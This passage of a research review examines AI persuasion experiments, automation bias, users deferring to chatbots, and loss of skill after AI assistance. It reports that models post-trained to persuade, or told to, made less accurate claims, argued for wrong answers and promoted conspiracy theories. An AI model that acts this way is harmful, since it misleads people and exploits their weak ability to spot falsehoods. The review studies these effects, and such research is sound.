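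Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, dated August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in how far they shifted attitudes. The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a *reward model*, which predicts how far a reply will move the listener. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, shifted attitudes by about 9 points, up from about 6 and roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

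The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and providing plenty of facts and evidence. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values did worse than the simple instruction.

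As persuasiveness rose, accuracy tended to fall. Fact-checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% when they gave it other instructions. That model was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points. About 30% of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

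The models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and it may have run short of good ones. If so, a model could be both accurate and persuasive, but training it only to persuade does not reward accuracy.

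### Steering people to right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz because quiz answers, unlike political opinions, can be marked right or wrong.

Participants answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

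Quiz takers working alone got 70% of the answers right. When a persuader argued for the right answer, they got 82% right if the persuader was Claude and 78% if it was a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they got 62% right with a human and 55% with Claude, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

The human persuaders here were ordinary people working for a bonus, so they were easier to beat than champion debaters would be. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison was also weaker because it used human results from the first experiment.

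At the first question of the quiz, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to follow Claude than a human persuader, but the gap narrowed by about a point with each question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Among quiz takers who remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, the share of Claude's advice they later followed fell from 73% to 61%. Human persuaders lost no influence in the same situation.

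People can therefore learn to distrust a machine that misleads them, at least when they know enough to notice they are being misled. They are less likely to notice on the questions where they most need advice.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude gained some of its influence from confident words such as "absolutely" and "definitely". In the contest with experts, however, the AI systems won even though they used fewer such words than the human persuaders.

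### Persuasion outside the experiments

All these studies paid people to take part in a conversation, whereas an ordinary campaigner has to get people's attention first. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world: "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, says this is probably true. Linch's definition of persuasion also includes building relationships, reaching a mass audience and capturing attention, which conversations between paid strangers do not measure.

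Text suits machines particularly well. In speech, an AI system could deliver facts only as fast as a listener could follow them, which might remove much of its advantage. The comparison with experts also put the human persuaders at a small disadvantage. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Canvassers working by text could normally paste in prepared material. A friend or a family doctor can also draw on trust that none of these persuaders had.

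The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

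Other effects have lasted better. In the Science study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories, the effect faded little over two months. It is still unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters for assistants people use every day.

### What happens to the listener's judgement

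Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to bypass that process. On this view, people who change their minds after weighing good evidence have used their own judgement, even if the evidence came from a machine. But when an AI system makes 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, the listener could check any one of them but not realistically all of them during the conversation.

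There is good evidence that people respond to reasons. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI system argue with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants' belief fell by an average of 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but by only 3.8 points when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Halving the length of the AI's replies did not noticeably weaken the effect. In a second experiment, a single message that addressed the participant's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

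Persuasion here seems to depend more on presenting the right evidence than on presenting a lot of it, although the first experiment was too small to rule out moderate differences between versions. Conspiracy theories may also differ from policy questions in how people can be persuaded about them. A theory often rests on a few factual claims, so one good rebuttal can weaken it considerably. A question such as how to fund the health service involves many considerations, so a persuader can keep adding points on one side.

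Listeners are poor at spotting false claims, whatever the topic. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People felt they had learned as much after hearing false claims as after hearing true ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

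In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The gap between these two effects was small enough to be due to chance. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checks, but participants rated the AI that promoted them as more informative than the AI that argued against them, and its arguments as stronger.

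Listeners can often tell whether a claim would support the conclusion if it were true, which may be why strong arguments did better in Petty and Cacioppo's exam experiment. But listeners usually cannot tell whether an unfamiliar claim is true, and an invented statistic can make a very strong argument.

When researchers told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised conspiracy belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. It remained about as good at reducing belief, so the instruction gave truth an advantage. This protection depends on whoever writes the model's instructions, and a listener cannot tell whether they have included it.

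People misled by the AI could still change their minds. After the version without safeguards had promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. This suggests that participants were still weighing evidence, but had been given bad evidence.

In ordinary life, someone on the other side might offer a correction like this, as happens in the group discussions Mercier and Sperber describe. In most of these experiments, though, the listener heard only one side, from a tireless advocate, and had to think of every objection alone.

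Warning people about AI persuasion can make them more resistant to it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut attitude change on political topics by about 48%. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no detectable difference when they told believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds.

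One possible explanation is that a warning helps most when there is a good case on both sides and the listener has heard only one. A warning may also make people dismiss arguments they should accept. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people who saw the warning could still tell good evidence from bad, so the smaller attitude change does not necessarily mean they judged it better.

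## Why people accept a machine's answer without checking it

The listeners in the persuasion experiments had not asked for the arguments they heard. But people who ask a chatbot a question want an answer and have usually found its answers good, so they seem to have little reason to resist. This can lead to what is known as *automation bias*. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) describes it as giving a machine's recommendations too much weight, checking them less and so inheriting its mistakes. A pharmacist might dispense a wrong dose because the software suggested it (an error of commission), or miss a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared (an error of omission).

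Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, are more interested in the thinking that comes before such errors, or fails to.

### A third system

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. An intuition usually comes first, and deliberation starts if that intuition seems doubtful. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is reasoning that a machine does for the person. It can supply an answer before the person has an intuition or begins to doubt it.

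Offloading a task to a machine is different from surrendering to it. Suppose a couple are choosing between two mortgages. If they have a chatbot work out the total repayments and then consider how likely they are to move house, they are offloading, because they still use the result in their own reasoning. If they ask the chatbot which mortgage to take and sign up for the one it names, they have surrendered, even if they would have chosen the same one themselves.

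Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident answers weaken the feeling of doubt that normally prompts people to deliberate. If so, people who accept an answer unchecked have often not thought of checking it, rather than decided that checking is a waste of time. A confident colleague might have the same effect, though. The experiments did not include a human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that people treat machines differently from other people.

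### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

The three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample. Participants tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. At first the ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

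Participants with access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who had the chatbot opened it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table shows how many puzzles people got right in the first and third experiments.

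| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, those with access rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

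The 79.8% figure overstates how often people gave up good reasoning, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people are tempted to give anyway. Accuracy fell by 14 points when the chatbot was wrong, but that average includes puzzles on which people never opened it. If the chatbot made no difference on those, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult it. By this rough estimate, when people accepted a wrong answer, they would have solved the puzzle on their own about a third of the time.

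Shaw and Nave's measure of surrender has the same weakness, because someone who worked carefully through the puzzle and made the same mistake as the chatbot would count as having surrendered. Across the experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, which counts as surrender. They overrode it and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, which counts as offloading, and gave a different wrong answer the other 7.1% of the time.

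The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, time pressure cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right when the chatbot was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation would help. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without payment and feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. Because participants received payment and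 feedback together, it is unclear which of them helped. Feedback this quick is rare outside a laboratory, and a forecaster may wait months for it.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender. When the experiments were pooled, each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds of surrender, as opposed to offloading, by about 4.4. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more resistant, although neither trait clearly predicted resistance in the second experiment. Good reasoners may resist partly because they can solve the puzzle themselves and so can see that 10 cents is wrong.

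### Is it reasonable to defer?

One objection is that people should defer to a source that knows more than they do, as passengers do with a railway timetable. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy in areas such as risk assessment, where a machine has a statistical advantage. Forecasting seems to be such an area.

Their results support the objection more than their choice of the word "surrender" suggests. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, averaged across the two kinds of puzzle, compared with 46% for people without it, so even a machine that was wrong half the time helped slightly. In the third experiment, access to the chatbot raised scores by about seven points among people who had no payment or feedback, but not among those who had both and were trying harder. An ordinary chatbot,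 without hidden instructions to make mistakes, would have been safer to rely on.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out this defence by making the advice almost always wrong. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants, asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got these details wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time and people with access to it declined 6% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with prewritten wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

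One of the later experiments also measured confidence. Without AI, people's average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right, so as a group their confidence closely matched their accuracy. Access to the AI, which was a bad source, raised their confidence to 75.9 and lowered their accuracy to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. These participants asked the AI for advice less often, and in the experiment that measured confidence, their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. But in three experiments with these stakes, people with AI declined to answer only 2–8% of questions, compared with 21–41% for people without it. In the last of the three, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does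 in many search engines, and people were just as reluctant to say they didn't know.

These results show how harmful deference can be, but they do not quite show that it was unreasonable. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects might expect the same here, and some stronger models did often answer most of the questions correctly. Still, a careful user might have realised from the questions that a model trained mostly on text is a poor source for details that few people would have bothered to write down.

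### When checking pays

Suppose a machine is right with probability *a*. A person who checks its answers corrects its errors with probability *d* and wrongly overturns its right answers with probability *f*. Accuracy without checking is *a*. Accuracy with checking is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*, which adds the right answers that survive to the errors that the person corrects. Subtracting *a* gives the change in accuracy:

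Gain from checking = (1 − *a*)*d* − *af*

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a machine gets 95% of answers right (*a* = 0.95), and that a person checking it corrects half of its errors (*d* = 0.5) but spoils 2% of its right answers (*f* = 0.02). In 1,000 answers, the person corrects 25 of the 50 errors and spoils 19 of the 950 right answers, so checking raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. If the person's skill fades and *d* drops to 0.2, they correct only 10 errors and still spoil 19 right answers, so checking lowers accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

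Checking improves accuracy only when *d*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the machine's accuracy, *d* is the chance that the checker corrects a wrong answer, and *f* is the chance that the checker spoils a right one. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the checker has to be more than 19 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. At 99%, the ratio has to be more than 99. A checker whose skill stays the same will therefore eventually lower accuracy as the machine improves.

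In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3% of the right ones. At those rates, checking would help only if the machine were right less than about 73% of the time, because with a more accurate machine people would reject more right answers than wrong ones. With payment and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of wrong answers and 7.8% of right ones, which raises the limit to about 84%. Both limits are slightly too high, because some people who rejected a wrong answer then gave another wrong one. People might also check differently if they knew how reliable the machine was.

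Di Santi and Florida propose a similar measure, which compares the person and machine together with whichever of them is better alone:

Amplification index = (combined performance − better performance alone) / better performance alone

If the machine in the illustration is better than the person, the index is +0.6% for the skilled checker and −0.9% for the one whose skill has faded. Di Santi and Florida cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often failed to beat whichever of the two did better alone. That would happen if people overturned too many of the machine's right answers, or if they accepted everything from a machine that is worse than they are.

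Checking only the doubtful answers works much better than checking them all. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time overall, but a tenth of its answers are doubtful and only 60% of those are right. Someone who checks just that tenth, with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.02, gains 0.019, three times as much as from checking everything. With *d* = 0.2, they still gain 0.007, whereas checking everything leads to a loss.

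People have trouble telling which of a machine's answers are unreliable. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people's average confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. They were somewhat more likely to be right when they felt surer, but their confidence would be a weak guide to what needs checking. The machine's own uncertainty estimates might be a better guide.

The formula also leaves out how serious each error is and how much effort checking takes. A hospital would accept staff querying several correct prescriptions to catch one fatal dose, while someone choosing a restaurant probably shouldn't check at all.

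### Checking at work

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Respondents described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them, for example by setting clear goals, comparing answers with outside sources or rewriting the output.

Respondents rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Each extra point of confidence that AI could do the task roughly halved the odds that they reported critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69 in log odds), while each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do it raised the odds by about 30% (0.26). Confidence in their ability to evaluate the output had a similar association. General trust in AI did not predict critical thinking once the researchers had accounted for confidence about the particular task.

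This is roughly what sensible checking would look like. People who think the machine is good at a task believe that *a* is high, and people who think they are good at it themselves believe that *d* is high. If both beliefs are accurate, people are checking where it is worthwhile. The survey did not measure their accuracy, and the laboratory results give some reason to doubt it.

Respondents' explanations suggest that people skip checking for several reasons. The most common was trust in AI or reliance on it, which 83 people mentioned, while 55 thought the task was too trivial. Another 44 lacked time, including a sales representative who said they could lose their job for missing a daily quota. Judging the answer was difficult for 58 people, often because they didn't know enough about the subject. Shaw and Nave's theory best fits the people who trusted or relied on AI. The sales representative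 knew about checking but didn't have time, and someone who can't read Portuguese will not check a Portuguese translation however much they doubt it.

The main reason people gave for thinking critically was fear of consequences, which 116 respondents mentioned. One pharmacist double-checked a professional document because errors might have led to suspension. Only 13 respondents mentioned wanting to develop their skills.

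All these figures depend on what people noticed and remembered about their own thinking, and someone who accepts an answer without thinking to check it is unlikely to remember the moment well. Lee and colleagues also gave respondents examples of critical thinking before asking about it, which may have led some to report more of it.

### Handing over personal decisions

The argument for deferring to a better source works when a question has a right answer that the machine is more likely to give. It is much weaker for a question such as whether to forgive a friend, which depends partly on what the person asking cares about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to look for people handing over such questions in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes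 Claude.

Research summarised by Anthropic measured three risks in conversations with AI: that the conversation could distort the user's view of reality, that the user delegates moral judgements, and that the user delegates actions that ought to express their own values. The summary puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

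In the worrying conversations, users typically asked Claude whether they were wrong or what to say to a partner, and Claude told them. Many seemed to send Claude's drafts word for word. Users rarely disputed its moral judgements, though they were somewhat more willing to question its advice on what to do. Anthropic describes these users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude going along instead of redirecting them. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, the machine was instructed to change people's minds.

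Sharma and colleagues count deference or the loss of a skill as disempowering only when it leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not fit their own values.

A single conversation seldom reveals whether harm occurred, so most of the figures describe a potential for harm. The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a message may not go back and tell the chatbot. Another Claude model rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but one level is a large difference on a four-level scale.

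Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk were more common in late 2025 than in late 2024, although the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. They also got a higher share of thumbs up than other conversations. The share was below average among users who seemed to have acted against their values, many of whom said they regretted it. But it was above average among users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, and people who don't discover that an answer was wrong have less reason to check the next one.

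## What happens to unaided ability after machine help

People who cannot do a task themselves struggle to check a machine that does it for them, so whether checking is worthwhile depends partly on whether people who rely on machines can still do the work alone. Researchers can test this by taking the machine away and measuring how well people do without it. Most of their experiments are short, and they concern fractions, reading, programming and medical examinations rather than forecasting or persuasion.

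Evidence that students learn less with AI does not show that experts will lose skills they already have. An hour with a chatbot could easily stop someone from learning a new topic, but it is unlikely to undo twenty years of practice.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which heavier users of AI did worse on measures of critical thinking. This could be because AI weakened their thinking, because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more, or both. A randomised experiment assigns people to work with or without the machine by chance, so their earlier habits are unlikely to explain a difference between the groups.

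### Fractions and reading without the chatbot

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments and analysed results from 1,058 of them.

In the first experiment, people worked through twelve fraction problems, starting with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and building up to three-step calculations. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The others worked alone. Then the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone tried the same three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

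People with the chatbot solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group, but they did worse after it was removed. The table shows the results for the final three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
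| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the gap. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 people with AI. The control group therefore lost far more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

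In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who got none right, about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group had a sidebar showing worked solutions to the easy problems. It disappeared when the AI group lost the chatbot, so any disruption from losing part of the screen affected both groups.

With these changes, the gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. It was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), and it was 7 points among people who had solved all three easy problems. The 6-point figure is the better estimate of the effect on fractions.

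The evidence that people give up more easily is weaker. In the second experiment, people who had used the chatbot skipped 10% of the final problems and the control group skipped 7%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). The clearest support comes from the reading experiment, where chatbot users skipped 8% and the control group skipped 1%. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds in that experiment as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that quickly.

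Skipped problems counted as wrong, so the solve rates mix ability with willingness to try. Dividing the average solve rate by the average share of problems attempted roughly separates the two. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for people who had never had it. Skipping therefore seems to account for about a third of the 6-point gap.

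People are unlikely to forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so most of the remaining gap is probably due to missed practice. The control group had just worked through a series of problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to one they had already tried. The chatbot group had seen the same problem, but many had only copied the answer.

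Liu and colleagues suggest that expectations also changed. After a machine has solved several problems in seconds, working alone may feel slower and more tiresome than before. This could explain the skipping, and if so the feeling might soon wear off. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours or builds up with daily use.

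### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the chatbot. Most (61%) had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. People who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. The people who asked for hints also skipped fewer problems, 5% compared with 13%.

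Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison does not establish cause, so it does not show that hints are safe and answers are harmful. People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, and those who chose hints may care more about doing well. However, the groups had similar scores on the three easy problems.

Similar scores on the easy problems are only weak evidence that the groups were comparable. People who never used the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group, though neither group had any help from AI. These non-users must have been more able or more motivated in a way that their scores on the easy problems did not reflect. The same could be true of people who asked for hints.

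A better test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives only hints. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had already run an experiment close to this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The experiment covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

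KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On a later test without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

This is stronger evidence than the survey answers that a chatbot's design matters. It does not show that withholding answers helped, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' material. Students who used GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group but learned no more, so success with the tutor was a very poor guide to what students could do alone.

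### Learning a new programming tool

Bastani and colleagues studied teenagers in class, but adults often learn on the job, where finishing the work matters more than learning from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic research project, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers use Trio, a software library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had tried it before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution.

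On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the programmers who had used the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. They had not worked significantly faster with the chatbot either, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to it.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging, which means finding and fixing errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and programmers had to correct the misunderstanding before they could continue. Those who used the chatbot seem to have learned less about debugging because they had fewer errors to work through. Debugging is also the skill programmers would need most if their job became checking code that AI had written.

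Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of people using the chatbot and identified six patterns of use. The four people who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. People who had the chatbot write code but also asked it to explain the code did at least as well.

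These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach, so the figures can suggest explanations but not test them. They do make it less likely that people simply learn in proportion to the time they spend. The slowest group learned least, and people who retyped the chatbot's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one recruitment platform, between a quarter and about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and used screen recordings to check. The same problem could affect other online experiments. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators. If some of their control group cheated throughout, its unaided scores would be too high. But people who had just lost the chatbot may also have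 turned to another one, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

### Doctors who already had the skill

All these experiments tested learning or, at most, refreshing something half forgotten. Better evidence on losing a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

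In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported a decline in adenoma detection without AI among 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

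After the centres introduced the AI, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. However, the main comparison is between unaided examinations before and after the introduction, and patients were not randomly assigned to those periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could explain the decline. The review's search found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

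Detection rates fell more in centres that started with higher rates, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers took this as a sign that even very skilled doctors can be affected. But some unusually high rates are partly due to luck, and those tend to fall afterwards with or without AI.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Six of the doctors had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal.

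Seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the doctors were no better or worse than before they used AI. Patients in the last period were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences would tend to raise the last figure, because older patients tend to have more growths and those with the disease had fewer. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so this result depends heavily on the other four.

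The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are precise enough to conflict with the Polish ones. The Polish doctors' adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high after AI as before. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes 0.69, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

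The difference may be real. AI had not noticeably helped the experienced Norwegians, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for other patients when their unaided results fell. Switching between aided and unaided examinations might make doctors less watchful without damaging their skill, and they could become watchful again once the AI is gone. Neither study can test this, and the Norwegian trial was not randomised either, since every doctor went through the periods in the same order.

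### Calculators, search engines and tutors

People had similar fears about calculators. Hembree and Dessart, in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986), combined 79 studies of their use in schools. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally became better at pencil-and-paper mathematics. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine), where sustained use seemed to hold average students back. Ellington's meta-analysis of 54 studies (2003) found that calculators did not hinder the development of mathematical skills, even when students could not use them in tests.

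This is good evidence that a machine can take over part of a task without harming the rest. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, and teachers usually decide when to allow one. A chatbot can take a whole problem stated in words and return the finished answer. The fourth-grade result also suggests that timing matters, since children that age are still learning arithmetic.

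*Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), a famous paper on search engines, reported that people remembered facts less well when they expected a computer to save them. It also reported that hard questions made people think of computers, which slowed them down when they had to name the colour in which a computer-related word appeared. Camerer and colleagues repeated the colour experiment in 2018 as part of a large replication project and found no such effect, and Hesselmann found no conclusive evidence for it in 2020. These failures do not refute the separate finding about memory, but they are a reason for caution about the AI experiments, most of which are too new for other teams to have repeated.

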